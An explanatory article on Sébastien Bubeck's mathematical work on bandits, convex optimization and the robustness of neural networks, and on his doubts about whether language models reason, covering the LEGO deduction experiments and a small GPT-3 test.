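# Sébastien Bubeck's research before GPT-4 and doubts that language models reason

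## Bubeck's theorems on bandits and convex optimization

Sébastien Bubeck is a mathematician who works on machine learning. For most of his career he proved theorems about how much a learner has to lose while finding the best option, or how many steps an algorithm needs to reach the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. Outside that field, people know him mainly for changing his mind about whether language models can reason. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled working for a year on a proof that they never could, until in 2022 OpenAI's then unreleased GPT-4 immediately solved the example he had chosen.

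Bubeck did his doctorate at the French institute INRIA in Lille from 2007 to 2010, spent a year in Barcelona, and was an assistant professor at Princeton from 2011 to 2014, according to Microsoft Research's *Research Activities*. He then spent a decade at Microsoft Research. The Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck* page gives his last titles there as vice president for AI and distinguished scientist. He left for OpenAI, which made GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and by September 2026 he headed its research in mathematics, according to Loupia's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (2026). His Microsoft Research biography lists five best-paper awards between 2009 and 2021, for work on online decision making, convex optimization and the robustness of neural networks.

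A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training runs through a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model computes a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary, a program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. This piece-by-piece output is called "autoregressive". Nearly all modern LLMs share a design, the transformer, in which each position in the text can draw on the others through an operation called attention. The network computes how relevant each other position is and mixes in information from it in proportion. Bubeck tried to settle by proof whether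 a machine built like this can reason or only imitate text in which people reasoned. He came to the question from two older subjects, bandits and convex optimization.

### Bandits and the cost of exploring

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has $T$ coins to play on $K$ slot machines. Each coin goes into one machine, and the gambler sees only what that machine pays. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and the options are called "arms". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to clinical trials in the 1930s, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient based on the results for earlier patients. Websites face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show.

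The measure of failure is regret. Write $X_{i,t}$ for what arm $i$ would pay in round $t$, a number between 0 and 1, and $I_t$ for the arm the learner picks. Then

$$R_T=\max_{i=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}X_{i,t}\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_{I_t,t}.$$

The first term is the total reward of the best single arm over the whole game, and the second is the learner's total reward. Suppose that over four rounds arm A gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1 and arm B gives 0, 1, 0, 1. A learner who plays B, A, A, B collects 2. Playing arm A every round would have brought 3, so the regret is 1. Someone who knew the future could have collected 4 by switching arms, but regret is measured only against the best single arm.

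Even a clever learner has the most trouble keeping this number small when the gap between the arms is neither large nor tiny. Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, and A pays 1 half the time. If B pays 1 in 70% of rounds, a hundred trials of each arm will almost always reveal that B is better, and the learner loses about 20 payoffs by playing A a hundred times. If B pays 1 in 50.1% of rounds, the learner may never find out, but would lose only 10 by playing A throughout. If B pays 1 in 51.4% of rounds, the gap is only about 1.4 times the typical chance fluctuation even after 5,000 trials of each arm, so the learner still cannot be sure which is better and has already lost about 70 by playing A.

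The general argument is similar. With $K$ arms, the learner must play some arm at most $T/K$ times. From that many samples, the learner cannot reliably detect an advantage of $\sqrt{K/T}$, and a learner who misses such an advantage for $T$ rounds loses $T\sqrt{K/T}=\sqrt{KT}$ in payoff. A precise version of this argument proves that for any strategy, there are payoffs that force an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

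In the adversarial version of the game, an opponent sets the payoffs and can choose them to make the player do badly. The standard method, Exp3, chooses arms at random with changing probabilities. After each play, it estimates the chosen arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of having picked that arm, and it records zero for all the others. The division gives more weight to losses from rarely played arms, so the estimates are correct on average for every arm. Exp3 then gives each arm a weight that shrinks exponentially with its estimated total loss. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

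Audibert and Bubeck closed that gap in 2009 in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*. They replaced the exponential with a power function, so that an arm that looks bad loses its probability less abruptly, and proved a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ with no logarithm. The paper also covers the easier case in which each arm's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. The extra factor there was $\sqrt{\log T}$, and they removed it with a second rule, MOSS. MOSS ranks arms by their average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and an arm loses the bonus once it has been played $T/K$ times, its equal share of the rounds.

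The practical improvement was small. The factor removed, $\sqrt{\ln K}$, is only about 2.6 for a thousand arms, and the new guarantee had a larger constant, 15 at the best tuning the paper reports, against 2.7 for Exp3. With those constants, the new bound is smaller than Exp3's only beyond some 25 trillion arms. But the theorem settled the rate. The upper and lower bounds now agreed up to a constant, so nobody needed to look for a method that scaled better in the worst case.

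Bubeck later called the logarithm "benign" in the blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019). In 2012 he and Alex Slivkins had built an elaborate algorithm that did nearly as well as possible both against an adversary and on ordinary random payoffs, where regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. About a year before the post, Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin proved the surprising result that the 2009 method, with the right power, already did both, though nobody had designed it to. That algorithm is only a few lines long, and for nine years its inventors didn't know how good it was. An upper bound on regret guarantees only a minimum level of performance, and the lack of a proof that a method can do something is very weak evidence that it can't.

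### Infinitely many arms

In bandit convex optimization, a panel of $d$ dials replaces the row of slot machines. Every setting of the dials is an arm, so there are infinitely many. Each day the operator picks a setting and learns a single number, that day's loss. The loss function may change from day to day. The problem would be hopeless without some structure, so each day's loss is assumed to be a convex function of the settings, a bowl with no separate dips, and the allowed settings are assumed to form a convex set. Regret is still the operator's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight.

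Methods from 2004 and 2005 estimated a slope from single function values and reached a regret of order $T^{3/4}$. This remained the best bound for the general problem for a decade, although $\sqrt{T}$ looked like the right order. In *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015), Bubeck, Koren and colleagues proved that $\sqrt{T}$ was correct in one dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a duality from game theory and gives no algorithm. If a player can keep regret low whenever the distribution of the cost functions is known in advance, then there is a single strategy that keeps it low against every sequence of costs. Bubeck and Ronen Eldan soon extended the result to any number of dimensions. Elad Hazan and Yuanzhi Li found an explicit algorithm, but its regret grew exponentially with the dimension.

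The first method to have everything at once came from Bubeck, Eldan and Lee (2016), in *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization*. With probability at least $1-1/T$, its regret satisfies

$$R_T\le c\,d^{9.5}\,\log^{7.5}(T)\,\sqrt{T}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent 9.5 belongs to the basic version. A variant runs in polynomial time, at the price of a further polynomial factor in $d$.

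One observed value gives very little information about a whole function, so the method estimates a blurred version of the cost function, in which each value is a weighted average over other points. A single observation is enough to give an estimate of this version that is right on average. Because blurring could hide where the minimum is, Bubeck and colleagues chose a blur for which convexity guarantees that low regret on the blurred costs means low regret on the true ones, up to a constant factor. As the algorithm becomes more certain where the minimum is, it focuses on a smaller region and blurs less there. An adversary could exploit this by drawing the algorithm into one region and then moving the minimum elsewhere, so the algorithm keeps running a test. The analysis shows that whenever the test fails, the algorithm has done better than any fixed setting would have and can restart without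 weakening its regret guarantee.

A power of 9.5 is so large that the older bound, which Rajaraman and Han (2026) give as $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, is the larger of the two only when $T$ exceeds $d^{36}$, even ignoring constants and logarithms. With two dials, that is about 70 billion rounds. Tor Lattimore's monograph *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out that, because of this steep dependence on dimension, one of the earliest algorithms would nearly always lose less in practice. The 2016 theorem showed that a certain kind of algorithm exists, but it did not provide a practical method for tuning machines.

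Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that the true power of $d$ was 1.5, based on what they called a heuristic calculation. They added that the conjecture might well be wrong and that $d\sqrt{T}$ might be possible. Ten years later, most of this is settled. Rajaraman and Han proved that no method can do better than order $d^{4/3}\sqrt{T}$, which rules out $d\sqrt{T}$. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, November 2026) achieved the conjectured $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. A factor of $d^{1/6}$ still separates the two bounds, and the new algorithm needs more computation per round as the game goes on, whereas the conjecture was for a method with almost no such growth.

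The proof bears on Bubeck's old doubts about language models because, according to Bakhtiari and colleagues, it grew out of discussions with one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They date their solution to the day the model first judged the argument correct. They also drew on their own earlier work on the problem, so this case doesn't show how much the model contributed.

### Gradient descent and acceleration

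Bandit problems are hard partly because the learner sees so little. Ordinary convex optimization is easier because the function doesn't change, and its slope as well as its value is available at any point. A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. In *Convex Optimization*, a monograph published in journal form in 2015, Bubeck (2014) explains that such functions are easy to minimize because local information about them has global implications. If $x$ is the lowest point in its own neighbourhood, it is the lowest point anywhere. If there were a lower point elsewhere, the line from $x$ to that point would slope downwards, and the graph, which cannot rise above the line, would drop below $f(x)$ right next to $x$.

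Gradient descent walks downhill. From the current point $x$ it moves to $x-\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction of steepest ascent and $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the function. The trouble comes from bowls that are steep one way and shallow another. Take

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(10{,}000\,x^2+y^2\right).$$

The step has to be short enough for the steep $x$ direction, so it is $1/10{,}000$ of the slope. That brings $x$ to zero in one step, while $y$ shrinks by $1/10{,}000$ of its value per step. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number $\kappa$, here 10,000. In general, a step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most $1-1/\kappa$.

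In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a method that replaces $\kappa$ with $\sqrt{\kappa}$. After each gradient step it carries on a little further in the direction in which it has just moved, by a fraction $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$ of the last move, which for $\kappa=10{,}000$ is about 0.98. The effect is large:

| For $\kappa = 10{,}000$ | Gradient descent | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed factor per step | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
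| Steps to divide the squared distance by about 2.7 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Steps to divide it by a million | about 138,000 | about 1,380 |

No method that uses only gradients can improve on the $\sqrt\kappa$ rate in the worst case. The algebra that proves Nesterov's method works is short, but the reason it works is notoriously hard to see. *A geometric alternative to Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent* (Bubeck, Lee and Singh, 2015) presents a different algorithm with the same rate and a geometric picture of how it works.

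If the curvature of $f$ is at least $\alpha$ everywhere, the gradient at any point $x$ gives a ball that must contain the minimum, with centre $x-\frac1\alpha\nabla f(x)$ and radius at most $|\nabla f(x)|/\alpha$. The algorithm also keeps a ball from earlier steps that must contain the minimum, so it draws the smallest new ball around the overlap of the two. If only the ball from the new gradient shrinks, each step multiplies the squared radius by $1-1/\kappa$, which is slow. But the same gradient also shows that $f$ takes lower values than those used to compute the old ball, so the old ball shrinks too. Their overlap is then a thin lens, and each step multiplies the squared radius by $1-1/\sqrt\kappa$. In tests on 40 datasets, the method needed fewer steps than Nesterov's but more than L-BFGS, a popular method that stores many past gradients.

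The monograph, which has a wider aim, gathers the main theorems on how many steps convex problems require, with proofs. Much of the material is organized around the "black-box" model, in which an algorithm has unlimited computation but can get information about $f$ only by querying its value or slope at chosen points. Counting queries makes it possible to prove lower bounds, because two functions with different minima can give the same answers to too small a number of queries. Within this model, Bubeck could match upper and lower bounds for several classes of functions.

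Nesterov's method also came up later in the debate over what language models can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who has since joined OpenAI, used ChatGPT to settle a question about the method that had been open for 42 years. It took him twelve hours, after he had spent more than 40 hours on the question without ChatGPT and without success. Ryu caught the model's errors and chose which leads to follow, so this too was joint work.

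### The reach of a theorem

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including adversaries and functions that nobody will ever try, so for those cases it is stronger evidence than any experiment. It gives no information about other cases, and performance can change abruptly once an assumption fails. Bubeck, Lee and Singh tested several methods, including their own, on a worst-case function for which no gradient method can beat the $\sqrt\kappa$ rate during the first $d$ steps, where $d$ is the dimension. None of the methods beat it during those steps, but soon afterwards three of them, including the one by Bubeck, Lee and Singh, began to converge much faster. The monograph has a similar case on a larger scale. Interior point methods, which use the formula for $f$ instead of querying it as a black box, need far fewer steps than the best black-box method.

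Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the monograph leaves out non-convex problems, so none of these results bears directly on whether an LLM can reason. A proof that it can't would require a lower bound like the one for bandits, valid for every setting of the parameters, and a definition of reasoning as exact as the definition of regret. Eldan and Yin Tat Lee, who proved the 2016 theorem with Bubeck, and Yuanzhi Li, another co-author on theoretical work, later joined him in testing GPT-4. Unlike the theorems, those tests covered a limited number of cases and gave no guarantee about the rest.

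## The universal law of robustness and the need for large networks

In 2021 Bubeck proved a lower bound that holds for every setting of a neural network's parameters. It limits how smooth the network can be, and it offers an explanation for why very large networks work well. Fitting $n$ data points means solving $n$ equations with the network's parameters as the unknowns. Such a system usually has a solution once there are $n$ unknowns, so about $n$ parameters should be enough. Yet practitioners train networks with many times more parameters than data points, and the larger ones often work better. Classical statistics suggests they should do worse, because a model with extra parameters can fit the noise in its training data and then fail on new data.

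Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, propose that the extra parameters pay for smoothness. Mark Sellke was a graduate student at Stanford at the time. Researchers already knew that a tiny, well-chosen change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify it. Images altered in this way go by the name of adversarial examples. A network resists them if its output cannot change quickly, and the usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change of input:

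$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Suppose a network outputs $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, an image must change by a distance of at least $2/L$ for the output to go from $+1$ to $-1$. A small constant therefore rules out adversarial examples close to the original image.

Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had conjectured a trade-off between size and smoothness in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020). In such a network, each neuron applies a fixed function, the activation, to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons. They conjectured that any such network with $k$ neurons that perfectly fits $n$ typical data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Each neuron adds about $d$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each input,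 so about one neuron per $d$ points is enough to fit the data. Under the conjecture, a smooth fit would take one neuron per point. They tried geometric, statistical and algebraic approaches but proved only weaker versions and special cases.

### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers almost any family of functions with $p$ parameters, including deep networks. It has three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only a little, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in $n$ and $d$.
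- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that every smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere.
- The labels are noisy, so that even the ideal predictor, which knows the true relation between inputs and labels, has a mean squared error $\sigma^2>0$.

A model whose training error is below $\sigma^2$ must have fitted some of the noise. If the error is below it by a margin $\epsilon$, then with high probability

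$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithms, for all functions in the family at once.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has $n=60{,}000$ training images of $28\times28$ pixels, so $d=784$ and $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise factor, a network with 60,000 parameters, one per image, has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{784}=28$. With 960,000 parameters the bound is 7, and it falls to 1 only at about 47 million. A Lipschitz constant of 28 guarantees an unchanged answer only for shifts smaller than $2/28$, or about 0.07, when a whole image has length 1.

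The bound applies to a function's maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so each training point can have a smooth bump around it that is as high as the point's label and fades to zero before it reaches the next training point. The sum of the bumps fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$. This function has $n(d+1)$ parameters, which are the $d$ coordinates and the label of each point. Similar constructions with fewer parameters match the law's tradeoff between parameter count and Lipschitz constant over nearly the whole range from $n$ to $nd$ parameters.

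### Why small smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof rests on a peculiarity of high dimensions. Take a random point on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions and look at its first coordinate. It could be anything from $-1$ to $1$, but its typical size is only $1/28$, and on more than 99% of the sphere it is smaller than 0.1. To get outputs of typical size 1 from this coordinate, one has to multiply it by 28, which makes the function 28 times as steep. Isoperimetry extends this to all functions. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

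$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution.

Now let the labels be coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$, and fix one function $f$ before drawing any data. To fit the data, $f$ has to equal $+1$ at about half the points and $-1$ at the rest. Its average must be far from at least one of these values, and $f$ takes that value with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Around $n/2$ independent points would all have to land in that rare region. The probability that $f$ fits the data is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. For MNIST's dimensions and $L=7$, the exponent is $-960{,}000$.

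A network offers many functions to choose from, and one of them might fit by luck. For $N$ functions, the union bound adds up their separate probabilities, which gives at most

$$N e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\log N-nd/L^2}.$$

This is negligible unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The last step is to count the functions. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid hardly changes the function. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, then $N=1{,}000^p$ and $\log N$ is about $7p$. A finer grid changes the factor 7 only logarithmically, so $\log N$ is about $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit therefore requires $p\gtrsim nd/L^2$, which is the law rearranged. The 2020 attempts involved measuring the whole set of two-layer networks at once. Starting from a single function made the proof short and meant that it required few details about the network.

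The same counting argument limits how smooth a network can be when it is made by distillation, where engineers train a large network and then train a small one to imitate it, as they often do. The small network's parameter count still sets the bound, and the size of the large one enters only through a logarithm.

The argument also gives a guarantee against overfitting. If all functions in a family are smooth and the family has far fewer than $nd/L^2$ parameters, none of them can fit the noise, so training error is a good guide to error on new data. When $L$ is small, the family can meet this condition with many more parameters than data points.

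### The comparison with image classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, a comparison they called highly speculative. For MNIST, they used 2018 experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Accuracy on adversarially altered images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

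The number of pixels is too high a value for $d$ in the law, because images of digits fill only a small part of the space of all possible images. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used a smaller "effective dimension".

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per image | 784 | about 200,000 |
| Effective dimension behind the prediction | 15 to 150 | roughly 700 to 7,000 |
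| Parameters predicted by the law | $10^6$ to $10^7$ | $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ |
| Parameters of robust networks by 2021 | $2\times10^5$ to $3\times10^6$ | $10^8$ to $10^9$ |

For MNIST, the prediction is somewhat high, but it is much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per data point, which gives tens of thousands of parameters. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were a couple of orders of magnitude too small.

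The ImageNet prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40, which would require some 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. They had a reason not to rely on that estimate, because data packed into a small region behave as if their dimension were higher. But the possible parameter requirements differ by a factor of more than 100, so the comparison is weak evidence that ImageNet models were too small.

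The theorem also doesn't cover what the experiments measured. It relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while Madry and colleagues reported accuracy on altered test images and limited the change to each pixel instead of the overall distance. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between these quantities a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes up this problem and proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits the training data below the noise level must do worse on slightly altered test data than on slightly altered training data. Smoothness keeps the training error low under small changes, while no predictor can get its test error below $\sigma^2$.

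### Noise, large weights and other data

Without noise, there may be a small, smooth function that fits perfectly, in which case no lower bound of this kind can hold. Low label noise also weakens the law, because $\epsilon$ cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, so the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$ is at most $\sigma$. If 2% of the labels $\pm1$ are flipped at random, $\sigma$ is 0.28, which would reduce the bound of 28 for the smallest MNIST network to about 8. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments from 2020 in which early stopping improved robustness.

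The limit on the size of the parameters matters because a single real number can hold any amount of information. One could list all the smooth functions, up to a small error, and use one enormous parameter to select an entry from the list. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that works this way and violates the law, though its activation function is so contrived that they could not describe it explicitly.

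The 2020 conjecture allowed weights of any size in two-layer networks, so their theorem left it open. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for activations made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU neuron puts a fold in the function, where the slope changes. At a typical point on one fold, no other neuron has a fold that could cancel this change. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change slope by more than $2L$, which limits the size of every fold, however large the weights are. The counting argument then works again. It fails for smooth activations because two neurons with huge opposite weights can nearly cancel everywhere, and much of that case is still open.

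The factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry, the assumption that real data are most likely to violate. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped it and assumed only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They obtained a weaker lower bound, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which leaves open whether about $n$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit. To suggest that they might be, they point to robust ImageNet models with only 10 to 100 million parameters.

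Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that applies to models of any size, because many points in a bounded space must lie close together. For MNIST, with $d=784$, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01, so the bound has no practical effect, but with an effective dimension of 15 it is about 2.

Further extensions followed in 2026. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

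- The original rate survives for distributions with heavier tails, but only if the number of parameters, including a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of data points. For 784-dimensional data this stops well short of $nd$, and Peter shows that some such limit is unavoidable.
- In a mixture of different kinds of data, the average isoperimetry constant can replace the worst one.
- For a model with $K$ outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant shrinks by at most $\sqrt K$, and not at all if the noise is independent of the input.
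- The data points may form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before, provided that there are enough of them.

All of these results are lower bounds, so a network with $nd$ parameters is not guaranteed to be smooth. Peter cites 2023 work by Simone Bombari and colleagues in which a simple type of network, the random features model, was not robust at any size they considered.

### What follows for language models

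The law gives a reason to expect small networks to be brittle, but applying it to LLMs takes several further steps. One easy step is to change the loss function. The original proof uses squared error, but *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for training language models.

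Smoothness is harder to carry over because text consists of discrete fragments, so it isn't obvious what a small change of input would be. The model turns these fragments into lists of numbers, but von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that attention is in general not Lipschitz even there. If a network's Lipschitz constant is infinite, a lower bound on it gives no information. They replace the constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Under isoperimetry, they find that a classifier needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit its data and keep that distance large. They suggest transformers as an application, but their experiments are on MNIST and a set of small photographs.

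It is also unclear whether LLMs fit their data closely enough for the law to apply. Von Berg and colleagues describe them as heavily overparametrized, with enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero. Das and colleagues are more cautious about current LLMs, which learn from web-scale data of uneven quality. If every predicted fragment counts as a data point, a model may well have fewer parameters than data points. Peter proves that a model with far fewer parameters than data points cannot fit the data much below the noise level, so the law would not apply to it.

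Even if all these steps succeeded, the conclusion would be about size and smoothness. The function made of bumps comes within a constant factor of the best possible trade-off between the two, and it is a smoothed lookup table. It stores every training example, returns the stored label nearby, and outputs zero far from all of them, which nobody would call reasoning. Bubeck could therefore hold that good networks have to be large and still doubt that an LLM of any size would do more than imitate.

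## Bubeck's doubts about reasoning and the attempt to prove them

Bubeck doubted that language models reason, and he described how that doubt developed on the Microsoft Research podcast in June 2025. He told Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not impressed him much. He thought it was "sort of parroting" the web, impressively but without intelligence.

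Bubeck changed part of this view after seeing an image from DALL-E, a model OpenAI presented in 2021 that produces images from written descriptions. The image showed a chair in the shape of an avocado. Because DALL-E could merge the two things, he concluded that it had some understanding of what chairs and avocados are. He still thought that such models could not reason, and he set out to prove that autoregressive transformers never could. After a year he had "something reasonable to show", along with the example that GPT-4 later solved.

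Bubeck told this story roughly three years after the events and named neither the theorem nor the example. He does not seem to have published the proof, so its assumptions and its definition of reasoning remain unknown.

The closest document from the time only partly fits the story. In June 2022 Bubeck was one of six authors of *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how transformers learn a simple kind of deduction. The paper counts "basic reasoning ability" among the unexpected behaviours that large transformers seem to show, and grants that pretrained transformers can perform reasoning tasks "to a certain extent". This is much milder than "never", although Bubeck may have had a more demanding kind of reasoning in mind for his proof, and a joint paper need not express everything that each author believes.

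### The case for the doubt

The best argument for doubting that LLMs reason is based on how they generate text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and produces each word fragment with one pass through them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs 96 rounds of attention for each fragment, however hard the question is. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that and the model has to answer immediately, it cannot carry them all out.

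The model also commits to each word before it writes the next. On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* in March 2023, Bubeck illustrated the problem with a sum like 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which is 588, and the task of changing one digit to make the total 595. A person tries one digit after another and finds that changing the 3 to a 4 works. GPT-4, Bubeck said, just picked a digit and failed. The model then predicted its next words from text that included the mistake, and went on to justify it.

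By then Bubeck considered GPT-4 intelligent, so he no longer took these weaknesses as proof that a model could not reason. He thought next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that generating text might need a somewhat different system that could plan and revise. The existing design does not completely rule out planning or revision. The layers can compute something about later words while choosing the current one, and a model can write that its last answer was wrong and start again.

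### LEGO, a test of simple deduction

LEGO stands for "Learning Equality and Group Operations". A puzzle consists of clauses such as a = +1, b = −a, c = +b, which imply that a is 1, b is −1 and c is −1. The clauses come in random order, so the model has to find where the chain starts and which clause comes next.

Most of the experiments used chains of 12 variables, with 120,000 puzzles for training. To see whether a model had learned a general method, Zhang and colleagues showed it complete puzzles but gave it the answers for only the first 6 variables in each chain. They then tested it on all 12, where guessing gives the right value half the time.

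They compared two designs, BERT and ALBERT. BERT has twelve layers, each with its own parameters, while ALBERT uses the same layer twelve times, like a loop in a computer program. Both take in the whole puzzle and give all the answers in a single pass, so neither is autoregressive.

Both models learned the task when trained with answers for all twelve variables. When they started from random parameters and had answers for only the first six, BERT did somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable and no better than chance after that. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and did better than chance on the ninth. It also mastered the seventh as soon as it had learned the first six, as one would expect if it had learned a single step and was repeating it. Scores varied considerably between runs, but ALBERT's advantage persisted.

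ALBERT's loop was imperfect, since it did not reach the twelfth variable. In other tests, models with twelve layers did well on chains of 20 variables after training on the first 14. They could not have done this by resolving one clause per layer. Zhang and colleagues suspected a more compact method but did not identify it. The models may have combined clauses. For example, b = −a and c = +b together give c = −a. Joining clauses in pairs like this halves the chain each time, so five rounds are enough for 20 variables. A fixed number of layers therefore limits reasoning less than it seems to.

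The models also learned a way to avoid following the chain. When they started from random parameters and trained on all twelve answers, they learned the last variable before almost all the others. The last variable is the only one that appears just once, and its value depends only on whether the puzzle contains an even or odd number of minus signs. A model can therefore get the value by counting the signs. This fails if the puzzle changes slightly, for example if a clause is repeated. In a = +1, b = −a, b = −a, counting the two minus signs gives b = 1, but b is −1.

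The shortcut also made the models worse at following the chain. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the first five variables, with or without the answer for the last variable in the chain. With the extra answer, BERT did worse on the sixth variable and ALBERT on the seventh. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) reports that such shortcuts also hurt transformers that have to keep learning new LEGO tasks.

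### Why pretraining helped

Zhang and colleagues also took a BERT model that had already learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text and trained it further on LEGO. It learned faster than a BERT that started from random parameters and handled the later variables far better. The researchers attributed most of this effect to something simpler than an ability to reason learned from ordinary text.

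The researchers first replaced signs such as "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols. Performance stayed the same, so the model was not relying on what it had learned about the signs. They then examined its attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. Some heads linked each symbol to its other occurrences in the puzzle, and others linked it to its neighbours. Solving LEGO requires both, because the model has to find the other place where a variable occurs and then carry a value across a clause.

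To test this explanation, they took a BERT with random parameters and trained two heads in each layer to produce these patterns on random strings of symbols. Although this training used no sentences, the network gained much of the advantage of pretraining. The researchers concluded that the advantage came mostly from these patterns and not from "reasoning".

That conclusion is about where the ability came from. The deduction consists of finding the next clause and carrying a value across it, so a network that combines these steps correctly is doing what the task requires, even if it learned the patterns from random strings. The ability was also narrow. In a harder version of LEGO, where each variable has six possible values, no model had much success more than one variable beyond its training.

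### GPT-3 on the same puzzle

The paper's appendix reports a small test of GPT-3, an autoregressive model. Zhang and colleagues gave the model, with no special training, a chain of 26 variables, a to z, with the clauses in order. Its first error was at g. When they added the instruction "Compute the variables from left to right", its first error was at o. The table shows some of the answers.

| Clause | Correct value | GPT-3 without the instruction | GPT-3 with the instruction |
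|---|---|---|---|
| f = −e | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| g = −f | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h = +g | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = −m | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| o = +n | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = −o | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Without the instruction, 25 of GPT-3's 26 answers match the sign in the clause, as if it had copied the signs and ignored the variables. This looks very much like the parroting that Bubeck described. With the instruction, 23 of the 26 answers follow correctly from the previous answer, including the answer for p, which is wrong only because the answer for o was. Adding one sentence moved GPT-3 from copying signs to mostly following the chain, though this was a single puzzle.

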